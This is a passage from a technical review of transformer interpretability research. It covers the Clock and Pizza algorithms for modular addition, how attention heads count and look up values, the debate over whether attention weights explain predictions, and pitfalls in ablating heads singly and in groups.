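Both models also learned to represent the numbers as points on circles. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Adding the angles gives 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. This is the Clock algorithm, which earlier researchers had found in a similar transformer. The model stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it can add two angles only by multiplying:

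$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta .$$

Learned attention can perform the multiplication, because attention weights that depend on one number multiply value vectors that depend on another. Heads with constant attention can only add vectors.

Zhong and colleagues found that the constant-attention model uses a different method, which they named the Pizza algorithm. It starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, and doubling that line's angle gives the answer.

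| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Angles | Distance of midpoint from centre | Angle of midpoint | Doubled angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 300° and 90° | 0.26 | 15° | 30° (1 o'clock) |
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 210° and 180° | 0.97 | 195° | 390° = 30° (1 o'clock) |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 30° and 210° | 0 | none | none |

The first two midpoints are on opposite sides of the centre, so the model has to treat opposite directions alike. Taking absolute values does this, and the approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$ also doubles the angle. A feed-forward layer can easily compute absolute values. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the resulting score for a candidate answer $c$ is

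$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

where $w$ sets the order of the numbers around the circle. The second factor is largest at the correct answer and is also the Clock's score. The first is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which is zero if the two numbers are exactly opposite, as 1 and 7 are. The model makes up for this weakness by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another.

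Accuracy cannot distinguish two models that are always right, so Zhong and colleagues introduced two more measurements. Gradient symmetricity compares how an output score responds to small changes in each of the two input vectors. In the Pizza algorithm only the sum of the vectors matters, so the responses should be identical and the measure should be 1. The Clock multiplies the inputs, so its responses generally differ. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, relative to its variation over all pairs. A low value means the difference largely determines the score, as the Pizza formula predicts.

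| | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

They also removed everything except a single circle from the models' number vectors. The constant-attention model's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular differences between the inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts. The learned-attention model's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With one circle left, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in the constant-attention model's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the angle doubling by running the feed-forward layer on every possible input, which shows that the layer doubles angles but not how it does so.

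To see how the two algorithms relate to attention, Zhong and colleagues trained models that mixed constant and learned attention in varying proportions. As the share of learned attention rose, one-layer models switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, with wider models switching at a larger share. One very wide model's measurements matched Pizza even with fully learned attention. Constant attention is therefore associated with the Pizza algorithm, but a model with learned attention may use it too.

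Researchers now dispute whether the models with learned attention implement the Clock. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) groups feed-forward neurons by the circle they respond to and examines the inputs to each group together. In models with constant attention and in models with learned attention, the pairs of numbers being added filled a disc, as midpoints do. If attention had already added the angles, pairs with the same answer would have landed on the same point of a circle. In the Clock model published by Zhong and colleagues, two dimensions of this disc accounted for more than 99% of the variance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds the same procedure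 in both kinds of model, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer to numbers at roughly regular intervals and the groups together single out one.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did, however, find differences between the two kinds of model. Gradient symmetricity separates them fairly well, though not in every case, and a few neurons in the learned-attention models respond to the sum of the angles. They describe learned attention as a weak source of multiplication. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (October 2026) still presents the older account, the Clock, as the established mechanism of the standard model.

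This dispute hardly affects the constant-attention model, whose heads only add vectors by design. The model clearly fits the third hypothesis, in which attention combines the inputs without selecting among them and the feed-forward layer takes the decisive step. Its four heads also show that a list of heads can explain little about a computation. Each head applies its own matrix to the same sum of vectors, and the model adds the results, so the four heads are equivalent to one matrix. Each head writes through a 32-dimensional value vector, which is more than enough for the 12 coordinates of the model's six circles. A model with one head could therefore run the same algorithm, but training may have divided the matrix among the four heads in any proportion. Removing heads would reveal these proportions, which don't affect how the model adds.

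### Sixteen heads that all count

*Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?* (Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues, 2025) examines whether heads divide a task or duplicate each other's work, using a trained one-layer transformer with 16 heads and no feed-forward layer. The input is a shuffled string of 0s, 1s and 2s followed by an equals sign. The model has to output "4" if there are more 1s than 0s and "5" otherwise, and then an end marker. The 2s don't affect the correct answer. Training strings contained up to 100 of each symbol, while the number of 0s in test strings was between 151 and 200, with a similar number of 1s.

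A head can count much as the bracket counter does, by attending equally to every 0 and 1 and ignoring the 2s. With $n_0$ 0s and $n_1$ 1s, and value vectors $v_0$ and $v_1$, its sum is

$$\frac{n_0 v_0 + n_1 v_1}{n_0 + n_1},$$

if we ignore the small constant contribution of the other symbols. This point lies on the line between $v_0$ and $v_1$, and passes the halfway mark exactly when the 1s become the majority. For 160 0s and 170 1s, it is 51.5% of the way to $v_1$, and each relevant symbol receives only about 0.3% of the attention.

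Zsámboki and colleagues tested each head in two ways. First, they fit a new linear classifier to the head's output to predict which symbol was in the majority. The classifier was more than 98% accurate for about half of the heads, and close to the 50% expected from guessing for about 40% of them. Second, they set all the other heads to zero and used the model's own final layer. All but one of the heads then scored 50%, and only two pairs of heads exceeded 80%.

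The two tests disagreed just as strongly for larger groups. A new classifier was nearly perfect with three or four heads, but the model's own final layer was perfect only with all 16. This is because most heads push the output strongly towards either "4" or "5", whatever the string contains. In the complete model these constant pushes balance, which also helps it produce the end marker at the right time. When most heads are missing, the pushes no longer balance, and the useful signal is too small to change the answer.

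A third measure supports this explanation. It uses the model's own output weights but measures only whether strings that should get a particular answer tend to score higher for that answer than other strings do. A constant push raises all the scores equally, so it doesn't affect this comparison. Groups of three or four heads again came close to perfect on this measure. Replacing the missing heads with their average outputs instead of zeros would have preserved the constant pushes, and a small set of heads might then have passed the ordinary sufficiency test.

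Zsámboki and colleagues also changed the attention weights directly. They removed all attention to the 2s and varied the ratio of attention between 0s and 1s. When the ratio was between 0.1 and 10, a classifier could be nearly perfect using any head, including those that had failed before. A moderately uneven ratio does little harm because it only moves the boundary from the halfway mark to another fixed point, which a new classifier can find. At extreme ratios, almost all outputs bunch together near one value vector. Performance also fell when they kept the ratio equal but let more attention go to the 2s. In this model, therefore, the query-key circuit separates good heads from bad ones, even though the good heads' attention is very diffuse.

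They describe the heads as a pseudo-ensemble, in which all the heads attempt the same subtask and the final layer combines their results with unequal weights. Part of their evidence is a correlation of 0.72 between the weighted average of the heads' individual scores and the whole model's accuracy during training. That correlation leaves about half of the variation unexplained, so the agreement between tests on groups of heads is stronger evidence.

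The task doesn't require 16 heads. Zsámboki and colleagues built a solution by hand that uses one head and one-dimensional vectors. When they trained models with a single one-dimensional head but larger token vectors, 17 of 100 runs produced a head that allowed perfect classification. They used more heads because larger models learned the task more reliably.

This case supports the second hypothesis, since the mechanism is real and easy to describe but many heads carry copies of it. A small fixed set of heads is enough if the researcher may refit the final layer, but not if the rest of the model is left unchanged and the other heads' outputs are set to zero. The details also vary with the starting weights. In one repeat, the model answered every test string correctly with either of two different pairs of heads and its own final layer, although the scores suggest that the test had only 16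 strings.

### A lookup that the attention map barely shows

The fourth case comes from two posts on a personal website that give few measurements, so it is weaker evidence. In *Attention Is a Learned Pointer Dereference* (2026), a model reads a string of memory bits followed by an address and has to output the bit at that address. The cells are numbered from 0, so if the memory is 0110 and the address is 10 (binary for 2), the answer is the third bit, 1.

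With a small memory, the two-layer model solved the task in a way that is easy to see. The first layer gathered the address bits at the final position, and a head in the second layer put almost all its attention on the right cell. With a larger memory, the two-layer model stayed only slightly above chance. Neither extra width nor longer training helped, but adding a third layer solved the problem.

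The follow-up post, *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, examines this deeper model. For most addresses, the final position hardly concentrates its attention on the correct cell. Yet flipping the bit in that cell changed the output about 99.5% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for any other cell. This test shows what the model computes, but not that it uses a compact mechanism, because any model that almost always gives the right answer would pass.

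Patching provides evidence about the mechanism. The author ran the model on an input and on a copy with the addressed bit flipped, then restored the original residual stream at one layer and position at a time. The places where this brought back the original answer formed a route through the layers from the addressed cell towards the final position. This route may help explain the uninformative map, because the final position doesn't need to attend to the original cell if an earlier layer has already copied the bit to another position.

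The author first considered two neater explanations and rejected both. One was that a particular layer refines a lookup that earlier layers begin. The other was that each head specialises in part of the memory. In that case, the important heads would have changed with the address, and a fixed set would have had to include all the specialists. In the looser account that remains, the extra layer helps to assemble the query in stages, and the lookup itself is spread over several heads and layers.

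This fits the second hypothesis only loosely. The route is a short description of where the bit travels, but it doesn't explain how the heads select the right cell. It also can't show whether a small fixed set of heads would suffice, because patching the residual stream replaces everything that earlier heads and feed-forward layers have written there.

### Whether small models are unusually tidy

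These experiments may have been bound to find neat mechanisms, because each task has a short exact solution, a handful of symbols or numbers, and plenty of training data. Predicting ordinary text has no known short solution, so a large language model may rely on many partial rules that do not combine into a simple mechanism. Some training methods may also favour neat mechanisms. Zhong and colleagues used a strong penalty on large weights, which they suspect pruned redundant circles from their model. Such a penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because the grid-walker models were trained without one and their value vectors still split cleanly into two codes.

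Even small models trained on clean data to perfect accuracy don't always learn a mechanism that researchers can recognise. Of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy, only 34% met their strict criterion for arranging numbers in circles. For models with two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. Some of the other models placed the numbers along lines or complicated curves, and the researchers left the algorithms of those models for later work.

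A result can also look untidy because researchers have described the model in unsuitable terms. An earlier study of modular multiplication reported that transformers use all frequencies, with no sparse structure like the few circles used for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes the same problem using exponents. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, their product is $3^5$, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents, which wrap round like the hours on a clock. This weakens the inference from "no structure found" to "no structure". It also supports the objection, because mathematicians had centuries to develop the right description of multiplication, and nobody has an equivalent for most of what language models do.

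Researchers could test the objection directly by making a task gradually larger or noisier and recording when a short description stops predicting the effects of interventions. The pointer model is a small step in this direction, since its attention became hard to read as the memory grew but patching still revealed a route. Researchers could also train models to memorise random answers, which follow no short rule, and check that their methods find no mechanism there. Networks with random weights can serve a similar purpose.

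The most relevant test would be on language models. If the grid-walker formula holds there, the value vectors of a diffuse head in an early layer should be close to a token code plus a position code, and their plain average should be able to replace the head's output. A researcher could make that replacement in a head that matters for some task and check whether the model still gives the same answers. In later layers the value vectors also depend on the surrounding text, so the formula would need more terms. The number of extra terms would roughly measure how much of the formula's simplicity is specific to small models.

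## What attention maps show and miss

Running a language model once produces an attention map for every head, so researchers often start with these maps. Intervening on the model often disproves two assumptions they tend to make: that the model relies on the positions with large weights, and that the heads with sharp, recognisable patterns carry out the computation.

### The 2019 debate over attention as explanation

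In 2019 many language systems were still recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. The network produced an internal state for each word, which contained information about the surrounding words too. A single attention layer took a weighted average of these states, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. Many papers presented the attention weights as a guide to which words were responsible for the prediction.

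*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance in text classification, question answering and logical inference between sentences. One measure was how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word, and the other was how much the output changes when the word is removed. The agreement score is 1 when two measures rank the words identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Agreement between attention and the sensitivity measure was about 0.4 on the sentiment of film reviews and about 0.1 on sorting newsgroup posts. With a simpler network that processed each word separately, both figures rose to between 0.65 and 0.69.

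Jain and Wallace then kept the trained models fixed and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but barely changed the prediction, and they often found some. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 in both cases.

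Simple algebra explains why such weights are easy to find. If $h_j$ is the state at word $j$ and $\theta$ is the final layer's weight vector, a two-way classifier outputs

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_j A_j h_j\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_j A_j s_j\Big), \qquad s_j = \theta \cdot h_j ,$$

where $\sigma$ converts a number into a probability. Only the weighted average of the scores $s_j$ matters. If a recurrent network has already spread its verdict over the whole review, so that every word scores −4.6, any set of weights gives a probability of 1%. Even when the scores differ, a review of 179 words has 179 weights and only two constraints: the weights must sum to one and their weighted average must stay the same.

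A transformer head outputs a vector instead of a single number, which constrains its attention weights more, but on long texts different weights can still produce the same output. With 64-dimensional value vectors and 1,000 positions, there are at least 935 independent ways to adjust the weights slightly without changing the head's output.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether attention identifies the most important inputs to the attention layer. They set either the largest weight or a random one to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and compared the effects. Removing the largest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more. But in the recurrent models they examined most closely, in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision, even though these models usually attended over ten or fewer sentences.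 They suggest that several sentences often contain enough evidence for the same answer.

They also removed attention weights in ranked order until the model's decision changed. Ranking them by size took fewer removals than a random order. Ranking them by how sensitive the decision was to each weight often took even fewer, doing so for more than half of the documents in ten of the 16 models that mixed information between words before attention.

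Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied mainly to Jain and Wallace. They accepted the weak correlations but objected to the search for alternative attention weights, because it let every weight vary freely and chose the weights separately for each text. A trained model has to compute its weights from the text, using one set of parameters for all texts. They therefore trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while attending differently. They succeeded on all four datasets they tried, but the attention patterns could not differ as much as Jain and Wallace's search had suggested.

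Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained models with uniform attention. On two news datasets, these models' F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) were within 0.01 of those of models with learned attention. On identifying diabetes from hospital notes, uniform attention lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706. Altering attention can reveal little about a task that a model does nearly as well with uniform attention, so they dropped the news datasets.

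In their last test, they used the attention weights to guide a simpler classifier that saw each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with weights from the model trained to attend differently. The original weights therefore contain information about which words are useful. However, the first model did not necessarily depend on the words that helped the second classifier.

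Both sides' main findings have held up. Attention is a noisy guide to importance, and a model can make the same prediction with a different attention map, but the learned weights are not arbitrary. Later work found that the results depend on the model and the task. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) repeated Serrano and Smith's removal test and got similar results on a standard recurrent network, but attention ranked importance more reliably in networks modified for that purpose. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's training method failed to produce different attention patterns on question answering or inference tasks.

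### Correcting for the size of the value vectors

Transformers add another reason for caution, because a large weight on a short vector contributes little, as the first-token example showed. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed scoring each position by the length of what it actually adds to the head's output:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \lVert A_{ij}\, W_O v_j \rVert = A_{ij}\, \lVert W_O v_j \rVert .$$

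The correction can reverse the order of two positions. Suppose a head attends to these two words and gives the remaining 35% of its attention to others:

| Word | Attention weight | Length of transformed value | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| verdict | 0.15 | 3.0 | 0.45 |

"The" receives more than three times as much attention, but "verdict" contributes more than twice as much to the output. The order reverses whenever the ratio of the lengths exceeds the ratio of the weights.

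Kobayashi and colleagues applied the score to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Within a head, the lengths typically varied by about 22% above or below their average. Two words at the ends of that range would swap rank only if their attention weights differed by a factor of less than 1.6, so the correction matters little for most pairs of ordinary words.

Correcting attention weights for vector length matters much more for BERT's separator token, a marker placed between and after passages. The separator receives much attention, but its transformed vectors tend to be shortest where its weights are largest (the rank correlation is −0.69), and its corrected score is small. This supports an earlier suggestion that heads attend to the separator when they have nothing to contribute. BERT also shortens the vectors of common words, although the attention a word receives is almost unrelated to how common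 it is. In a German-to-English translation model, the corrected scores matched words with their translations more accurately than the raw weights did.

However, the correction uses only the length of each contribution and ignores its direction, so it cannot show when contributions cancel. In the bracket counter, the contributions of opening and closing brackets differ only in sign, so the corrected map of a string of brackets is as uniform as the original.

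Cancellation between heads causes a similar error. In the two-head lookup described earlier, head A writes $1.2x_2$ from the second position and head B writes $-1.2x_2$. If the contents have length 1, both heads' corrected maps give that position a score of 1.2, although nothing from it remains in their combined output. Adding the two heads' vectors before measuring the length gives the correct scores, 1 for the first position and 0 for the second. But a head in a later layer may also cancel what an earlier head wrote, and no calculation within one layer can reveal that.

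The score also doesn't account for how later layers use the output. If one position contributes (0, 5) and another contributes (1, 0), the first scores five times as high. But if later layers use only the first coordinate, the second position alone affects the answer.

### Whether sharp heads are the important ones

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares sharpness with importance in TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts values in a table from examples supplied with it. The model has 18 layers, each with three heads that pass information between blocks of features in the same row. The researchers tested the model on two artificial formulas, $y = ab + c$ and the square of the sum of 50 features.

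In the first layer, heads 0 and 2 were almost equally sharp, with a normalised entropy of 0.22 for both on the first formula. There the heads attend over only four blocks, so this is about as sharp as putting 94% of the attention on one block. Removing head 2 changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the largest effect of removing any other head in any layer. Removing head 0 had almost no effect.

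Diffuse heads sometimes mattered too. Head 1's entropy was at least about 0.6 in every reported layer. On the 50-feature formula, removing it from its most important layer changed the predictions by 0.035 standard deviations, while removing the sharper head 0 from any one layer changed them by at most 0.023. These effects are small and come from only two formulas, and removing one head at a time may not reveal computations that several heads duplicate. Still, the first-layer comparison shows that equally sharp heads are not always equally important.

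Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, carried out a larger test on three language models that use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. The models had to do four tasks:

- **Indirect object:** complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with "Mary".
- **Greater-than:** complete "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17" with a number above 43.
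- **Successor:** continue a sequence of days, months or numbers.
- **Variable binding:** read where two people live, then name the city of one of them.

For each task, Xu selected the five heads whose attention best matched a pattern suited to the task, such as attending from the end of the sentence to the correct name. Xu then replaced their outputs with averages and compared the effect with that of removing five random heads in the same layers. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the figure for random heads in brackets.

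| Task and attention pattern | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object: attends to the correct name | +7 (+3) | −17 (−10) | −18 (−0.5) |
| Greater-than: attends to the first year's last two digits | −69 (0) | −1 (0) | −5 (0) |
| Successor: attends to the latest item | −38 (−21) | −81 (−58) | −2 (−21) |
| Variable binding: attends to the correct city | +37 (−8) | −27 (+6) | −9 (−6) |

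The attention pattern for greater-than identified five heads that are necessary in Pythia, but in OLMo it identified heads whose removal hardly changed accuracy. For variable binding in Pythia, removing the selected heads raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token and less to the cities, and Xu concludes that their output interfered with the task. Excluding first-token heads from the selection produced a set that was necessary in Pythia, but in OLMo it removed the heads that mattered.

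Pythia's 7-point gain on the indirect-object task is weaker evidence. Removing random heads gave an average gain of 2.7 points with a standard deviation of 4.0, so the difference could be chance. Xu classes the heads that attend to the correct name as correlates, which show the expected pattern without causing the answer. But these heads seem to matter when a different group, which attends to the repeated name, is missing. Removing that second group alone lowered accuracy by 33 points, and removing both groups lowered it by 53. If the effects simply added up, removing both would have lowered it by 26.

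Some of the disagreement between a head's attention pattern and its importance comes from how they are measured. Xu selected heads for the successor task by comparing their attention to the latest item with their average attention elsewhere. Pythia's top head on this measure gave the latest item only 7% of its attention and the previous item 91%. Accuracy can also hide a head's effect. Removing the greater-than heads in OLMo barely changed accuracy but reduced the lead of valid years over invalid ones in the model's output scores from 5.0 to about 3 points.

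These experiments show that a recognisable pattern is poor evidence that a head matters without an intervention on that head. They provide much less evidence about diffuse heads, because the selection favoured heads that concentrate on particular positions. A diffuse head could be included only as a random control.

### Programs that reproduce attention maps

An attention map with no obvious pattern may still follow a simple rule. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) searched for such rules automatically in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They recorded a head's attention on simple children's stories, gave a language model a summary, and asked it to write a Python program that would reproduce the attention matrix from the text alone. They did this for all 1,664 heads in BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama and a three-billion-parameter Llama model, then chose the best program for each head from all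 the programs written.

Their measure of fit divides the overlap between the two matrices by their union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})} .$$

Here $A$ is the real matrix and $\hat{A}$ is the program's version. A score of 0.70 means the two agree on where about 82% of the attention goes. The paper reports average scores of 0.69 for GPT-2, 0.74 for TinyLlama and 0.79 for Llama, although its appendix gives 0.61 for GPT-2 and 0.67 for TinyLlama. BERT's heads were harder to fit. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that a substantial fraction of heads score below 0.60.

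Short programs can therefore describe many attention maps fairly well, but a good fit may reveal little about the head. For 96% of GPT-2's heads and nearly all of TinyLlama's, the best program was written for a different head, which suggests that many programs are generic. Many of GPT-2's heads matched programs that attend mostly to the first token. If a head gives that token 90% of its attention, a program that gives it 100% scores 0.82, even though it ignores the other 10%, which may contain all the content. One line of code can perfectly reproduce the map of any uniform head, including both the bracket counter and a head that averages word meanings.

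Hayes and colleagues also tested the programs by replacing the heads' attention matrices with the programs' output, starting with the best-fitting heads and leaving the value pathways unchanged. They could replace 30–40% of the heads before the models' scores on six sets of multiple-choice questions fell significantly. They conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do.

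The researchers' own comparison with deletion weakens this conclusion. GPT-2 answered the questions about as well with the heads deleted as with them replaced by programs, until roughly half the heads were gone. The same was true of TinyLlama up to about a third. We cannot tell from this test whether the programs correctly describe what these heads do or whether the heads do nothing the questions require. Replacing heads with programs did work better than deleting them in Llama, and also in GPT-2 when the researchers measured how well it predicted the next word in the stories.

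The choice of program still matters. Giving only 5–10% of heads programs from the wrong category increased perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by more than 1,000%, far more damage than deleting the heads caused. A head that should attend to a nearly empty vector will write unwanted content if its attention moves elsewhere. A program can thus correctly predict where such a head attends even though the head's main role may be to add nothing.

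### What high and low entropy justify

Low entropy justifies a claim about what a head reads on a particular input. If position $k$ receives nearly all the attention, the weighted sum is

$$r = v_k + \sum_{j \neq k} A_j\,(v_j - v_k),$$

which differs from $v_k$ by at most the remaining attention multiplied by the largest distance between value vectors. The head is therefore close to copying one position, unless $v_k$ is so short that the small remainder outweighs it. Whether the model uses the copy is a separate question that requires an intervention, as head 0 in TabPFN shows.

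High entropy justifies the claim that a head cannot pass on a single position's content at full strength. If no attention weight exceeds $m$, then changing one position's value vector by a length $L$, with the weights fixed, changes the weighted sum by at most $mL$. In the counting model with 16 heads, that limit is about 0.3% of $L$. Such a head can still take part in an exact count or lookup.

If diffuse attention weights are the same for every input of a given length, as in the bracket counter, the value vectors are the next thing to examine. If the weights change with the input, small differences between them may still carry information, but a researcher can't tell from entropy alone whether they do.

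Selecting heads for low attention entropy is a poor way to search for a mechanism, because it includes heads that attend to a vector close to zero and excludes heads that compute by averaging. If a model still performs its task after a researcher removes the sharpest heads, the mechanism may be in the diffuse ones. To test this, the researcher also has to remove the diffuse heads, both individually and together.

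## Removing heads singly and in groups

Removing heads is the most direct test of whether a fixed set of them performs a computation. In pretrained language models, researchers report sets ranging from a handful of heads to several hundred. Some of this variation comes from differences between the models, and some from how researchers choose heads, how they remove them and what they compare the results with.

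### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known fixed set of heads comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues. They traced GPT-2 small's answer "Mary" in the indirect-object task, the sentence about Mary and John described earlier, to 26 of the model's 144 heads, and explained what each group of heads does. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from "John". Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

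It also includes heads that complicate the explanation. Negative name-movers make the right answer less likely, and backup name-movers contribute little until someone removes the main name-movers.

The circuit still usefully describes one small model, but later work raised doubts about how much a list of heads explains. According to Li and Subramani, Merullo and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. The two tasks may use the same procedure, or those heads may be useful for many tasks. Li and Subramani also tested five newer models, removing the components that were on the indirect-object list but not on another task's list. This harmed the indirect-object task little more than removing random components did. Xu's comparison of attention patterns showed that the important heads also vary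 between models.

### How other heads make up for a missing one

Backup name-movers are an example of self-repair, in which the rest of the model partly makes up for a removed head. McGrath and colleagues (2023) called it the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

Suppose a main head adds 3 to the right answer's lead over the wrong one. A backup head in a later layer adds 2 only if the residual stream doesn't already contain the answer.

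| Heads removed | Lead of the right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Main head | 2 |
| Backup head | 3 |
| Both | 0 |

Removing the heads one at a time suggests that the main head contributes 1 and the backup contributes nothing. Removing both shows that the answer depends entirely on the pair. If any positive lead is enough for a correct answer, accuracy stays perfect after removing either head alone.

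Backup heads are only one source of self-repair. A head that normally suppresses the answer may suppress it less when a head that promotes the answer is removed. Normalisation can have a similar effect. Suppose two heads write vectors of length 3 and 4 in perpendicular directions. Their sum has length 5, and rescaling it to length 1 reduces the second head's contribution from 4 to 0.8. With the first head removed, rescaling reduces that contribution only to 1, so it is larger than before although the second head's output hasn't changed.

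Removing one head therefore measures its contribution minus whatever the rest of the model does to replace it. Removing heads in groups helps, but there are too many groups to try them all. A model with 1,152 heads has about 663,000 pairs and 17 trillion groups of five. Researchers need a rule for choosing which to remove, and the result depends on that rule.

### Faults in the removal itself

An ablation can also go wrong because of a coding error. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined existing code that was meant to remove single heads from GPT-2 small. The code set part of the attention layer's output to zero, but the layer's output matrix had already mixed the heads together by that point.

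For example, suppose a layer has two heads that produce the numbers $a$ and $b$, and the output matrix turns them into the vector $(a+b,\ a-b)$. Removing the first head should leave $(b,\ -b)$, but setting the first coordinate of the output to zero leaves $(0,\ a-b)$, which still depends on both heads.

Huang compared the faulty method with a correct one that zeroes a head's values before the mixing. The task was to complete a repeated list of four words. Across all 144 heads, the effects from the two methods were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.057), and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads.

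Accuracy can also hide the effect of removing heads, as it did for the greater-than heads in OLMo. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the word lists right and 0% of a set of simple additions. Accuracy on the additions therefore cannot fall, and on the word lists the model could become less confident without changing its answers. Huang instead measured the log probability of the right answer, which can change in both cases.

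The third safeguard is to compare the chosen heads with others on data that wasn't used to choose them. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the word lists and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them worsened performance by 0.41 nats on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for other heads in the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws from the whole model matched the chosen five.

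These heads clearly matter for copying, but they may matter for other tasks too. Huang compared their effect on copying with their effect on the additions, and 7.8% of random draws showed a difference at least as large. In a larger repeat of the experiment, 27% did. So even a well-controlled ablation can show that a head is important without showing that it does anything specific to the task. Huang also only set heads to zero and never replaced them with averages, so the usual objection to zeros applies.

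### Four heads together

The clearest contrast between single and group ablation comes from *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026). Xu trained a small transformer, with 51 million parameters, on children's stories mixed with a retrieval task in which the model reads a secret code word in a passage and has to repeat it when asked later.

Xu chose heads by how much their output varied between examples. A head that always outputs the same vector scores about 1, and a head whose output varies in many directions scores higher. When the model learned the task, the scores of four of the 16 heads in the first layer rose from about 2 to more than 20. Xu then set heads to zero in the trained model.

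| Heads removed from the first layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| Head 3 | 0.831 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 |
| All four | 0.151 |
| Four other heads | 0.847 |
| All 16 | 0.129 |

Removing the four heads one at a time produces losses that add up to 0.37, but removing them together produces a loss of 0.69. Testing only single removals would have missed almost half of the effect. Removing the four other heads worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text nearly as much as removing these four did, but it didn't harm retrieval, so general damage doesn't explain the result.

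On average, each of these heads puts between 14% and 27% of its attention on the code word, far more than any other head in the layer does. Most of its attention still goes elsewhere, so these heads would not look sharp on an attention map. A small set of heads can therefore be necessary even when no head concentrates on the relevant position.

The set is specific to one trained model. Xu trained six copies from different starting weights, and the method chose different heads in each. In one of the other copies, removing the four heads chosen for it lowered accuracy from 0.526 to 0.273. Removing heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 from its first layer lowered accuracy to 0.251, and Xu concludes that both copies use these heads. But head numbers don't correspond across models trained from different starting weights, so in this copy these were effectively four arbitrary heads. The reported control removed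 heads from later layers, so the experiment can't show whether these four are special or whether removing any four first-layer heads would hurt retrieval.

Xu also tested larger pretrained models on copying. In these prompts, a random token A is followed by a random token B, and the model should predict B when A appears again. Heads that attend from the second A back to B are called induction heads. Removing three of them lowered accuracy from 4.05% to 0.25% in Pythia 1B and from 1.00% to 0.05% in OLMo 1B. Removing four lowered it from 4.80% to zero in OLMoE 1B-7B.

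Removing the chosen heads eliminated nearly all of the ability in each model, but the models had little to begin with. OLMo went from 20 correct answers out of 2,000 to one. In OLMoE, removing random heads from the same layers also lowered accuracy to 1.30%, so much of the loss is not specific to the chosen heads. When Xu tested a broader selection of 11 heads in Pythia, the results of the random controls varied widely. One random set raised accuracy from about 4% to 36%, and eight others produced accuracies between 0.65% and 28.3%. These results support the claim that a small set of heads is necessary, but testing a task that the models could do would provide much stronger evidence.

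### Copying in communities of heads

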